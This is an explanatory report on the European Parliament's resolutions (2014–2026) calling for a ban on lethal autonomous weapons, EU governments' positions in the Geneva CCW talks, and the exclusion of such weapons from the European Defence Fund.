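# The European Parliament's call to ban lethal autonomous weapons and the response of EU governments

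## What the dispute is about and who can decide it

Since 2014 the European Parliament has called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, most prominently in a September 2018 resolution and in January 2021 guidelines on military AI. Parliament could not bring about such a ban itself, because only states can make a weapons treaty. National governments decide the EU's foreign and defence policy, and they disagreed with one another. Austria wanted a treaty early on, while France and Germany for years preferred something weaker. International talks on these weapons take place in Geneva under a UN convention that works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Parliament does vote on EU spending on defence research, and in 2021 it got autonomous weapons excluded from that funding.

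### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Much of the debate starts from a definition by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person switches it on, its sensors search for something that fits a stored "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where. Selecting a target and attacking it are the weapon's "critical functions", so a weapon that only steers itself does not meet the definition.

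The definition does not require artificial intelligence either. The ICRC notes that air-defence systems can be autonomous weapons, though they generally run on simple rule-based software. Even a landmine fits the definition. Software that uses AI to recommend targets to an officer falls outside it as long as the officer makes the decision.

The ICRC distinguishes remotely piloted drones from autonomous weapons because a person chooses the drone's target and fires. The crew may be on another continent, and the aircraft may fly much of its route by itself.

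Ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles are a different and older case. The American Phalanx entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how the gun searches for and detects a threat, evaluates it, tracks it, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, with no input from an operator during the engagement. Under the ICRC's definition, this is an autonomous weapon. European companies make comparable systems, including the Goalkeeper of Thales in the Netherlands and the MANTIS of Rheinmetall in Germany. Such guns worry people less than newer weapons do because they fire at missiles and other projectiles, mostly where there are no civilians, and because a human supervisor can usually cancel the attack.

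Loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it, are less reassuring than the ship's gun. Operators steer many of them by remote control, but others, such as the Israeli Harpy, which looks for radars, can find and attack targets on their own. The principle is the same as in the ship's gun, but the munition moves and is used for attack rather than defence, and the scene below it can change between launch and strike. The ICRC counts the use of such "offensive" weapons among the trends that are loosening the limits armies have so far kept to.

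The legal difficulty is sharpest for a drone that chooses human targets itself, because whether a soldier may lawfully attack someone depends on what that person is doing. A fighter who surrenders is no longer a lawful target, and a civilian becomes one only while taking a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC doubts that any stored target profile can account for such changes. In August 2026 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that the world was "dangerously close" to the autonomous targeting of humans, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). The world may be even closer than they warned, since Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, mentions press reports of civilian deaths in Ukraine linked to autonomous weapons. Such deaths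 do not prove that the weapons were targeting people, though, because a munition that targets vehicles also kills whoever is inside.

States agreed on their own description only in September 2026, in the expert group that meets under the Geneva convention. They call it a characterization, which commits them to less than a definition. It covers any combination of weapons and technical components that is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating it. The word "capable" makes the characterization broad. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained before the text was adopted without a vote that neither a system's purpose nor its primary function matters. A weapon that its crew normally fires by hand would therefore count if it also has a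 mode that works without them. The chair also said that a weapon falls outside the characterization if the attackers have themselves picked out a particular enemy formation, which is a "specific group of targets". If they have named only a class of objects and the weapon finds the members, it stays within the characterization.

It is still unclear which components count as part of an autonomous weapon. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", but the negotiators dropped those words, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines the consequences. In a network of sensors and launchers, different nodes may find, confirm and strike a target on different days. Under the new wording, it may be impossible to tell beforehand which nodes belong to the weapon, and a state might have to submit a sensor that is not itself a weapon to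 a legal review.

### Where human control would draw the line

"Meaningful human control" is the usual term for what people must keep if a weapon's use is to be acceptable, namely some degree of judgement over the use of force and some power to intervene. States have never agreed on how much of either is required. On most readings, a piloted drone meets the standard and a drone that hunts people on its own does not. The disagreement is about weapons between these two, and much of it concerns timing.

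If control means that somebody can stop each attack as it happens, a supervised ship's gun may count as controlled, but a loitering munition out of radio contact does not. The same munition can count as controlled if it is enough for a commander to fix beforehand what it may attack, where and for how long. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, leaned towards control in advance. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the measures it listed included limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks, along with a way to deactivate the weapon or have it neutralise itself.

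The ICRC also wants such limits and effective supervision. It says that before commanders switch on the weapon, they must judge whether every strike it could make would be lawful, which they can do only if the limits are tight. Sari disagrees that this can be fully settled in advance. The law obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and Sari argues that this duty applies to the particular person or object under attack, which nobody can identify until the weapon has found it. If Sari is right, prior assessment can never be complete, and either a human must look again before the strike or the machine does part of the checking.

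The word "select" is also ambiguous. An operator tells a weapon to find enemy vehicles of a certain type, and it finds one. Sari points out that one can say either that the weapon selected the target or that the operator began the selection and the weapon finished it. A government that prefers the second description can say that humans chose the targets of almost any munition.

This may be why hardly any government speaks against human control as such. Russia called it important at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 but added that each state should choose its forms and methods, according to an automatic transcript that appears under the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United Nations recorded that Türkiye accepted the expert group's references to control on the understanding that they create no new legal standard and do not require constant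 direct control. Austria told the preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control. These governments disagree about whether an international rule should set how much control is enough.

### What states could agree on

The scope of a full ban depends on how it defines lethal autonomous weapons. Under the ICRC's definition, it would cover guns that have protected warships since 1980. Parliament called for a ban on weapons without meaningful human control. That would spare many existing systems, but the ban's reach would remain unclear because "meaningful human control" has no agreed meaning.

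The two-tier approach prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The ICRC would prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would limit the targets, area, duration and situations of use for all others. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 also had prohibitions and limits, but it chiefly prohibited weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which are already unlawful. A drone that attacks soldiers, and whose maker could show that it reliably spares civilians, would be illegal under the ICRC's proposal but might well be legal under the draft.

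Governments could also settle for a political declaration, a statement of principles that creates no legal duties. A declaration is easier to agree on than a treaty because it needs no ratification and other states can't enforce it. But without enforcement, it is less useful to anyone who wants a limit that holds in wartime.

The last option is to add no new rules and rely on existing international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions. Russia told the preparatory meeting that this law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that such weapons could reduce harm. Both sides agree on the first point, and the ICRC argues that existing law already forbids some autonomous weapons outright. The ICRC still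 wants a treaty because it believes general rules do not make the limits clear to developers and commanders, and military practice may become hard to reverse while each state works out those limits alone.

### The convention in Geneva

The main forum for this dispute is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in October 1980. The convention itself contains general provisions, while the prohibitions and restrictions are in protocols that states join separately. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists five protocols, on undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The last dates from 2003. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties to the convention, 99 of which have joined the 2003 protocol.

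Any party may propose a new protocol, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have an encouraging precedent in the laser protocol of 1995, which outlawed a weapon before anyone had used it. But the parties decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto. A state that dislikes a protocol can therefore prevent the others from adopting it, even though it could simply decline to join. In November 2026 nearly 100 countries favoured negotiations on a binding ban, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, but this did not produce a mandate for them. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an account sympathetic to a treaty, reports that Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" and that the other delegations dropped it.

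Governments tolerate this partly because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the CCW. A group of willing states could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the countries with the most advanced weapons could decline to join.

### Who decides for the European Union

All 27 EU member states are parties to the CCW, though the Union itself is not, and they can defend a common position there if they agree on one. Under Articles 24 and 31 of the Treaty on European Union, the European Council (heads of state or government) and the Council (ministers) decide foreign and security policy, usually by unanimity. Article 31 permits majority votes in some cases, but not for decisions with military or defence implications. Under Article 4, national security remains the sole responsibility of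 each member state. A single government can therefore prevent a detailed EU position on autonomous weapons, and even if all 27 agree, any one of the CCW's 128 parties can prevent the result they want. Without a common position, each government can act alone or with partners from outside the Union, as Austria, Belgium and Ireland did when they joined four other countries in October 2026 to propose treaty negotiations.

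Parliament is consulted on EU foreign and security policy but does not decide it. Article 36 obliges the High Representative, the EU's chief diplomat, to consult Parliament regularly on the main choices and ensure that its views are duly considered. Parliament may also question the Council and make recommendations to it. Its resolutions are not binding, though they can embarrass a government or give arguments to one that already agrees. Article 24 rules out legislative acts in this field, so Parliament cannot use its role in lawmaking, where it has most of its power. If the Geneva talks did produce a protocol, each member state would join it separately, and any parliamentary approval would come from national parliaments.

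Industrial policy works differently, and it covers the EU's defence industry programmes even though their products are weapons. Article 173 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the Union to support the competitiveness of its industry. Laws on that basis follow the ordinary legislative procedure of Article 294, which requires Parliament and the Council to adopt the same text. The Council normally needs only a qualified majority, so a single government cannot block a law. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint defence research and development, was created this way, and Parliament could make its agreement conditional on limits to what the fund would finance. A negotiating mandate in Geneva requires neither EU law nor EU money, so Parliament has nothing comparable to withhold there. Its power over weapons development also extends only to what the EU budget finances,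 so a government can develop an autonomous weapon with national funds, or buy one abroad, without Parliament's consent.

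## Parliament's calls for a ban, 2014 to 2026

On 27 February 2014, Parliament called for a ban in a resolution on armed drones that passed by 534 votes to 49. In one clause, it asked the member states, the Council and the High Representative to ban the development, production and use of weapons that can carry out strikes without human intervention. The clause did not name a treaty or a forum for negotiating one. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that has worked for a ban since 2012, includes the clause in *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018).

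Parliament made a more specific demand on 5 July 2018, when it adopted its recommendations to the Council for that year's UN General Assembly. It called for urgent negotiations on a ban on "weapon systems that lack human control over the use of force" and for a common position among EU governments. The vote was 390 to 103, with 110 abstentions, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe*.

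### The resolution of September 2018

On 12 September 2018, Parliament adopted a resolution devoted entirely to autonomous weapons, by 566 votes to 47 with 73 abstentions. Six political groups tabled the final text: Greens/EFA, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Socialists, the liberals, the left-wing GUE/NGL and the Eurosceptic EFDD. Greens/EFA's *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018) nevertheless presents the resolution as a Green initiative.

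The European Parliament's official summary *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) describes LAWS as weapons that select and attack "individual targets" while humans lack meaningful control over these two critical functions. Unlike the ICRC, Parliament included the lack of control in its definition. That made a ban easier to support, since hardly anyone defends uncontrolled weapons. The word "individual" suggests a demanding standard of control, because a commander who restricts a loitering munition to one area and one type of radar still hasn't decided which radar it will hit.

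Parliament's examples ranged from missiles capable of selective targeting to learning machines that decide whom, when and where to fight. It excluded "automated" and remotely operated systems, as the European Science-Media Hub's *Debate on killer robots* (2019) reports, but did not explain how an automated weapon differs from an autonomous one. A ship's gun that follows simple rules could count as automated, and perhaps a missile that compares its sensor data with a stored list of targets could too.

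In calling for a ban, members argued that machines cannot make humanlike decisions about distinction, proportionality and precaution, and that people must take part in lethal decisions because they remain accountable for them. Members also warned that a weapon might malfunction because of badly written code or an enemy's cyber-attack, and that countries might enter an uncontrolled arms race. The resolution cited warnings from the technology world as well. *European Parliament Passes Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2018), from CHAI, a Californian AI research centre, lists a 2015 letter by more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers, a 2017 letter by 116 company founders, and a pledge by 240 organisations and 3,089 individuals never to develop such weapons.

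Some of these reasons support a ban better than others. The argument about humanlike decisions depends on the state of the technology, and would weaken if software could recognise a soldier who is surrendering. The danger of cyber-attack is a reason for secure weapons and a reliable off switch more than for a ban on autonomy, because hackers can also attack a remotely piloted drone through its radio link. The accountability argument is stronger because it would still apply if the machines became accurate. The fear of an arms race best explains why members wanted an international ban and not just a European one.

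Parliament asked the High Representative, the 28 member states and the European Council to adopt a common position "as a matter of urgency", before the CCW parties met about ten weeks later, in November 2018. The position was to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions, "including during deployment" (Conn, *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*, 2018). Parliament also urged them to work towards negotiations on "a legally binding instrument prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems", and wanted EU defence funding to exclude such weapons. It was still asking for a common position in January 2021.

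Federica Mogherini, then the High Representative, had answered members in the debate the day before the vote. According to Daphne Psaledakis of Reuters, she told them that the subject might look like science fiction but was not. Her position was more modest than what members were about to demand. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) set it out in *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (2018). She held that international law applies to all weapons, that humans must make the decisions on lethal force and remain accountable for them, that the CCW is the right forum, and that policy should not hamper civilian research.

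These points did not include a treaty, although the service added that regulation should define the "prohibited aspects" of the technology. It also wrote that the resolution reflected Mogherini's position. This was accurate on human control, but Parliament wanted negotiations that would lead to a prohibition. Mogherini promised to raise the matter with EU defence ministers and to keep consulting the "Global Tech Panel", a group of technology experts and foreign-policy officials.

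### What the centre-right had wanted

The joint resolution replaced seven separate motions, listed in Parltrack, an independent database of Parliament's procedures. The EPP had tabled its own, *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (Gahler, Preda and colleagues, 2018), on 5 September. It defined the problem much more narrowly and would have counted a weapon as autonomous only if its designers had specifically made it able to modify its own built-in logic, disregard its original tasking and change its rules of engagement without human interaction.

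Almost no weapon would meet that definition. Even the Harpy carries out the task its operators gave it when it attacks a radar, as does a drone that hunts soldiers in an area its commander has chosen. Few armies would want a weapon that disregards its orders, so a ban based on this definition would have required them to give up very little.

The motion asked for working definitions and a common position that included meaningful human control, but it did not call for a ban. It also warned that "too many self-imposed restrictions" could make Europe lose its technological edge if other major powers did not accept similar rules.

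Gahler and colleagues set a stricter standard for control than their definition of autonomy would suggest. They considered control meaningful if the operator could change the weapon's task or end an engagement to comply with humanitarian law. A loitering munition beyond radio contact would fail that standard, though it would not count as autonomous. A common position along these lines could therefore have restricted some real weapons, depending on how governments applied the control requirement.

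A week later the EPP signed the joint text, which had a broader definition and called for a binding prohibition. The joint text left out the warning about Europe's technological edge. The party may not have changed its mind, because it had objected to limits that Europe imposed on itself, and a treaty would also limit any rival that joined.

The joint text also kept some of the EPP's reassurances. It excluded automated systems, and the European Parliament declared that EU forces operated no lethal autonomous weapons. European navies had guns such as the Goalkeeper, so the declaration could be true only if those guns counted as automated or as sufficiently controlled. The EPP's motion had explicitly exempted such guns, as weapons designed to defend against missiles, munitions and aircraft.

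The six groups had therefore agreed to ban weapons that, by their own account, European armies did not have. Their agreement on a treaty was still substantial, since France and Germany were not ready to support one. But we can't tell from the vote whether the EPP and the Greens would have agreed about the Harpy. Psaledakis reports that most speakers in the debate supported the resolution, but some feared that legislation would hold back civilian AI research, or that Europe would be at risk if it gave up weapons that others kept.

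### A ban and a last resort

Parliament returned to the subject on 20 January 2021 with guidelines on military and civilian uses of AI. The rapporteur, who drafts such a text and steers it through Parliament, was Gilles Lebreton, a French member of the nationalist Identity and Democracy group. The article *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI*, from the defence publisher Janes, quotes his view that AI "must always remain a tool".

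The guidelines explained human control more fully than the 2018 resolution. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial intelligence*, a human must at all times be able to correct, halt or disable a system if it behaves unexpectedly, hackers attack it or a third party gets hold of it. Taken literally, "at all times" rules out any munition that loses contact with its operator after launch.

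People must also bear ultimate responsibility, and it must be possible to identify the human responsible for a decision. This makes the 2018 point about accountability more practical. Knowing that humans are accountable in general does not help the victims of an unlawful attack if the commander, the operator and the programmer can all blame one another.

Parliament also recalled its demand for a common position and for negotiations on a prohibition, and insisted on both an EU-wide strategy against LAWS and a ban on "killer robots". But in the same text it allowed for LAWS as a "last resort" and said they should be considered lawful only under strict human control.

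Under the 2018 definition, this is a contradiction, because LAWS are weapons without meaningful human control and so cannot be used under strict human control, even as a last resort. The text makes more sense if LAWS has the ICRC's broader meaning, which covers weapons with and without adequate control. Parliament would then have wanted to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others, much as in the two-tier approach. The wording gives this reading some support, because Parliament wanted to prevent LAWS "capable of attack without meaningful human control", a qualification that would be redundant under the 2018 definition.

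But Janes also quotes a passage that fits this reading badly, under which the decision to select a target and take lethal action "must always be made by a human". If a human always selects the target, the weapon is not autonomous even under the ICRC's definition. Sari describes a looser reading of "select", under which a commander's order to find a certain type of vehicle would count as selecting a target, and ordinary loitering munitions might be lawful. If a human must instead choose the particular vehicle, the guidelines amount to a ban on nearly every autonomous weapon.

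The phrase "last resort" is odd because the laws of war forbid an army to use an unlawful weapon even as a last resort, and do not generally require it to try every other weapon before using a lawful one. Members may have wanted to add an ethical limit to the legal one. But a government could also use the phrase to justify developing these weapons, since they must be developed before they can be used as a last resort.

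Members had disagreed during drafting about how far to go. Parltrack records amendments to the foreign affairs committee's opinion on the guidelines. One would have invited Russia and the United States to halt all design, prototyping and production of LAWS, and another would have forbidden any AI system to decide automatically to end a human life. The proposals also included a warning that authoritarian states would ignore European rules and seek a military advantage at the member states' expense, similar to what the EPP had feared in 2018.

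### Why the majority shrank

The guidelines passed by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. Supporters made up 53% of those voting, compared with 82% for the resolution of September 2018. The drop is poor evidence that Parliament was retreating from its call for a ban.

Support had varied almost as much within 2018. The July recommendations included the call for a ban among many other UN matters, and 65% of those voting supported them. Two months later, 82% of those voting in the same Parliament supported a text about autonomous weapons alone. In November, Parliament repeated its call to ban exports of products used to make such weapons in a resolution on arms exports that also demanded an embargo on Saudi Arabia. According to the European Parliament's *Council’s annual report in accordance with the operative provision 8*, the vote was 427 to 150 with 97 abstentions, or 63% in favour. These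 differences are easier to explain by what else each text contained than by changing opinions of autonomous weapons.

The 2021 guidelines also covered judges' use of AI, health care, transport and self-driving cars. In them, Parliament asked the Commission to consider a moratorium on facial recognition and called for a ban on mass social scoring, in which public authorities rate citizens' behaviour. A member who wanted to ban autonomous weapons could have voted against the guidelines because of any of these subjects.

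Some opponents may have wanted a stricter ban. *Artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels-based defence news service B2, describes the position on weapons as firm but reports that some considered it too weak. However, the Legal Affairs Committee had approved its draft by 16 votes to 4, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, and that draft already contained the last-resort clause. Many of those voting were also new, because there had been an election in 2019 and the British members had left in 2020. Support for a ban may have fallen somewhat between the two votes, but these other causes could account for most of the drop.

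### The AI Act leaves weapons out

The guidelines also asked for a common European legal framework for AI that covered military uses. The Commission proposed its AI Act three months later, in April 2021, and left out systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The final law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. Its preamble bases the exemption on the member states' responsibility for national security and the special character of defence policy. It also describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. An AI system sold to both armies and civilians must still meet the Act's requirements for its civilian uses.

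Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Act reflects Parliament's 2021 demands on civilian uses of AI much more closely than its demands on military uses. It prohibits certain kinds of social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition, but it sets no standard of human control for weapons.

### After the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed what Parliament wanted from military technology. On 22 January 2026 it adopted a resolution on drone warfare by 483 votes to 68, with 76 abstentions. The rapporteur, Reinis Pozņaks, a Latvian member of the conservative ECR group, argued that drones and autonomous systems had "fundamentally changed the nature of conflict", according to the ECR Group's *SEDE backs ECR-led report on drones and modern warfare*. MEPs noted that drones had inflicted more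 casualties in Ukraine than any other weapon, and that Russian drones had entered the airspace of several EU countries.

The full text of the European Parliament's *Drones and new systems of warfare* (2026) has 327 paragraphs, most of them about getting more and better drones quickly. It calls for anti-tank and anti-personnel drone units from company to brigade level. It also calls for "swarm autonomy", in which groups of drones coordinate themselves, to become part of Europe's defence industry, partly to "preserve the Union's technological edge". The EPP had made the same argument about Europe's technological edge in 2018, but it did not appear in that year's joint resolution.

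The text does not call for a ban or a treaty. Its preamble cites six of Parliament's earlier resolutions, but not those of 2014, 2018 or 2021 that dealt with autonomous weapons.

In paragraph 180, Parliament asks member states to follow international law and to keep lethal force under meaningful human control through a "human-in-the-loop principle". "Human-in-the-loop" usually means that a person must approve each attack, which would be stricter than the 2021 requirement that somebody be able to halt the system.

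Other parts of the resolution are hard to reconcile with such a principle. In paragraph 177, members urged the Commission to promote AI for the European drone industry and recalled Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, and the technology that let Ukrainian drones "autonomously identify and engage military targets". They also wanted operators to have places to train in "autonomous targeting". If a drone identifies and engages its target autonomously, no human is in the loop, unless approving the whole mission beforehand counts.

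Paragraph 57 recommends "drone strike teams with autonomous decision cycles" for the brigades of national armies. Members may have meant teams of soldiers who can act without waiting for orders from above, rather than drones that no soldier directs, because the preceding paragraph praises Ukraine's decentralised drone units, which platoons control. Members did warn of fully autonomous swarms and targeted assassinations, but they treated these as threats for which military and civil planners must prepare and did not propose to prohibit them.

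The groups that had backed the 2018 resolution mostly supported this one too. According to the roll call in HowTheyVote.eu's *Drones and new systems of warfare*, all 170 EPP members who voted supported it, as did 102 of 111 Socialists. The Greens, who had led the campaign for a ban, voted 35 to 1 in favour, with 13 abstentions. Only The Left, the successor to GUE/NGL, voted overwhelmingly against, by 34 to 2. As in 2021, members were voting on a long text, and those who wanted to help Ukraine or protect airports from drones had good reason to support it whatever they thought of autonomous weapons.

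Parliament never withdrew its earlier demands, and a resolution about drones did not have to repeat them. Still, the resolution addressed autonomy in weapons in several places, mainly to ask for more of it. The European Commission's reply, *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), gives even less prominence to the remaining safeguard, human control over lethal force. Its summary of Parliament's requests covers financing, supply chains, testing and public awareness, but does not mention human control.

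## The exclusion of autonomous weapons from the European Defence Fund

Parliament had more success restricting EU funding for autonomous weapons than calling for a treaty to ban them, although the restriction took two attempts. Parliament first tried to exclude these weapons from the European Defence Industrial Development Programme, the Fund's forerunner, which had €500 million for developing military equipment in 2019 and 2020.

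### The failed attempt of 2018

On 13 March 2018, Parliament approved its negotiating mandate for the programme by 471 votes to 195, with 24 abstentions. Members wanted to exclude weapons of mass destruction, banned munitions, incendiary weapons and fully autonomous weapons that can strike without meaningful human control, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *MEPs approve first EU programme dedicated to the defence industry*. Agence Europe's *Go-ahead for Françoise Grossetête for negotiations on programme to support defence industry* (2018) lists the Greens, GUE/NGL and the German Socialists among the opponents. The vote was about subsidies for the arms industry as a whole, so their votes against the mandate do not show that they opposed the exclusion.

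The European Parliament's official summary of the September 2018 resolution dates this mandate to 13 March 2013. That must be an error, because the Commission did not propose the programme until June 2017.

The governments offered much less. A table in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the fourth trilogue* (2018) compares the two sides' positions after talks on 22 May. The Council's mandate of 15 May mentioned autonomous weapons in a recital, an explanatory clause without binding force. Under this recital, the eligibility of products "specifically designed to carry out lethal strikes without any human control" would be "subject to developments in international law". They could therefore receive EU money until international law prohibited them. As long as states negotiated only in the CCW, Russia or any other party could keep these weapons eligible by blocking a protocol.

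The negotiators kept the recital, and Regulation (EU) 2018/1092 contained no binding exclusion of autonomous weapons. Parliament approved it anyway on 3 July 2018, about ten weeks before its resolution on autonomous weapons. The European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT), which opposes EU subsidies for the arms industry, protested the same day in *The European Parliament allowed for a further step towards EU militarisation* (2018) that the vote would help companies develop controversial weapons.

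### From a recital to a binding rule

When the Commission proposed the much larger European Defence Fund, also in 2018, it used almost the same recital and did not mention autonomous weapons in the binding articles. Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, an analysis for the disarmament organisation Article 36, traces what happened to the text. The recital was still in both of the Council of the EU's October drafts, the *1st Presidency Compromise Proposal* (2018) and the *2nd Presidency Compromise Proposal* (2018). Austria, an early supporter of a treaty, chaired the Council at the time. But the chair's job is to find wording all governments can accept, so the drafts are poor evidence of what Austria wanted.

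Parliament added a binding exclusion. Its first amendment used the definition from its September 2018 resolution, which had also called for such an exclusion. The final wording is stricter than the recital but narrower than the amendment.

| Text | Human control | Over what | Targets | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's recital | Any | Engagement | Not specified, but strikes must be lethal | No |
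| Parliament's first amendment | Meaningful | Selecting and attacking | Individual targets of any kind | Yes |
| Final Article 10(6) | Possibility of meaningful control | Selection and engagement | Humans | Yes |

In *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons*, a note for the French think tank IRIS, Santopinto (2024) reports that member states had preferred "sufficient" human control and that Parliament made them accept "meaningful". The adjective may matter less than Santopinto suggests, because an EEAS statement on the Geneva talks that used the phrase "sufficient human supervision" also required humans to "make the decisions with regard to the use of lethal force". Taken literally, that is stricter than requiring the possibility of meaningful control.

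It is less clear who asked for the narrower wording. The Council's drafts do not attribute positions to individual governments, and neither Turek nor Santopinto names a government that objected. France is an obvious candidate because it preferred weaker instruments in Geneva. Santopinto also reports that France wanted fewer restrictions in the AI Act, to preserve Europe's strategic autonomy. But the Act came later, so any conclusion from it about what France did in the negotiations on the Fund would be a guess.

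Parliament's position on the Fund passed by 328 votes to 231, with 19 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *European Defence Fund 2021–2027*. All 27 governments then voted for the regulation, which dates from 29 April 2021. Turek considers this significant because some of them had opposed the term "meaningful human control" in international talks and now accepted it as a legal test. But accepting it required little of them, because the test applies to projects that seek money from the Fund, and no army had to change its purchases or its way of fighting. This may also explain why governments that resisted a treaty could agree to the exclusion.

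### What the words cover

Article 10(6) of *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) excludes from funding products and technologies that international law prohibits. A separate rule excludes projects to develop lethal autonomous weapons that offer no "possibility for meaningful human control" over how they select and engage targets in strikes against humans. Turek infers from this that lawmakers thought existing international law insufficient. The inference is plausible because the separate rule would be redundant if all these weapons were already illegal.

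Lawmakers defined 24 terms in the regulation, but not "lethal", "autonomous" or "meaningful human control". The ordinary meaning of "lethal" covers anti-tank weapons, which kill the crew, but not weapons that only disable people or jam their equipment.

The word "possibility" is probably the largest concession, because a company only has to ensure that soldiers can control the weapon, not that they will. A munition might have one mode in which an operator approves each strike and another in which it attacks by itself. It would be an autonomous weapon under the characterization that states agreed on in Geneva in 2026, because it can attack without an operator, but it appears to be eligible under the Fund's rule because it can also be used with one.

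Santopinto sees a similar difference between "control" and "decision". Requiring a human decision before each attack would have prevented companies from using EU money to build a machine that chooses whom to kill. Lawmakers required only control, so a company can build that machine as long as it also provides for a supervisor, even one who only watches. This reading gives little weight to the word "meaningful", since a supervisor who lacks the information or time to intervene does not have real control. Still, because the regulation does not define the term, it would be hard to prove that the Commission had broken the law by accepting such a supervisor.

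The phrase "selection and engagement decisions" covers both critical functions, whereas the Commission's recital covered only engagement. It is less clear whether humans must control both. If a drone finds a soldier and an operator then approves the shot, the operator controls engagement but arguably not selection. Parliament's first amendment also referred to "individual targets". Without that phrase, it is easier to argue that a commander controls selection by naming a type of target and an area.

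The phrase "strikes against humans" is ambiguous. If it means only strikes aimed at people, the exclusion would not cover many battlefield targets, and a company could use the Fund to develop an anti-tank munition that operates without any human control. If it also includes strikes that will foreseeably kill people, the company could do so only if the target vehicles were empty. Turek connects the phrase with the campaign against "anti-personnel" autonomous weapons, which fits the narrower meaning.

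The Fund may still support "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes". Early warning systems are not weapons, but "countermeasures" is harder to interpret. Santopinto thinks lawmakers had air defence in mind. A system that shoots down only missiles does not strike humans, so the exception matters for systems that can also hit piloted aircraft or ground targets. Santopinto points to reports that Russia has fired its S-300 air-defence missiles at ground targets in Ukraine. An army may therefore use a weapon to attack even if it was designed for defence.

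### Three borderline cases

A drone that attacks only unmanned vehicles would be eligible for funding, even if nobody could control it after launch, because its strikes are not against humans. Parliament's first amendment might have excluded it, depending on whether a weapon that destroys only machines counts as lethal. In practice, the drone would have to tell an unmanned vehicle from a crewed one and detect people nearby, and its owner might later load a different target profile. The Commission would have to decide whether to assess the drone by its intended targets or by what it could hit after a software update.

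It is less clear whether the regulation excludes a munition whose operator has a few seconds to abort. The operator has some control because they can stop the attack, and the regulation sets no minimum time. Whether that control is meaningful should depend on what the operator can do in those seconds. An operator watching one munition approach a clearly visible target may have time to notice a mistake, but one supervising twenty at once probably does not. People also tend to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. The best reading of the regulation is that an abort button alone is not enough, but a company could reasonably argue from the word "possibility" that it is.

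Target-recognition software that fits many weapons would most likely be eligible, because the exclusion refers to the development of "weapons". The rule just before it, on illegal products, also covers "technologies", and lawmakers mentioned intangible components elsewhere in the same article, so they evidently knew how to include software and did not do so here. A project to build the software into a particular weapon would be ineligible if that weapon met the exclusion's other conditions. But a general-purpose program could receive EU money, and a company could put it into an uncontrolled weapon years later.

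A third of the Fund's €9.45 billion is for research, and it is unclear whether a study of autonomous targeting counts as developing a weapon.

### How the Commission checks applications

The companies themselves make the first check. They usually apply as a consortium of at least three organisations from three countries, and fill in a form asking whether their project involves ethically sensitive matters, from human cells to AI. If it does, they must write an ethics self-assessment. In guidelines that Turek describes, the Commission asks which functions of a weapon will be automated or autonomous and whether AI could make it indiscriminate. For software that supports human decisions, applicants must explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the process.

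The Commission then screens the proposal with the help of independent experts. If they find serious ethical issues, the proposal goes through a longer ethics assessment, which may lead to conditions in the funding agreement. Before the relevant work starts, the participants must also obtain any approvals that national or local ethics bodies require.

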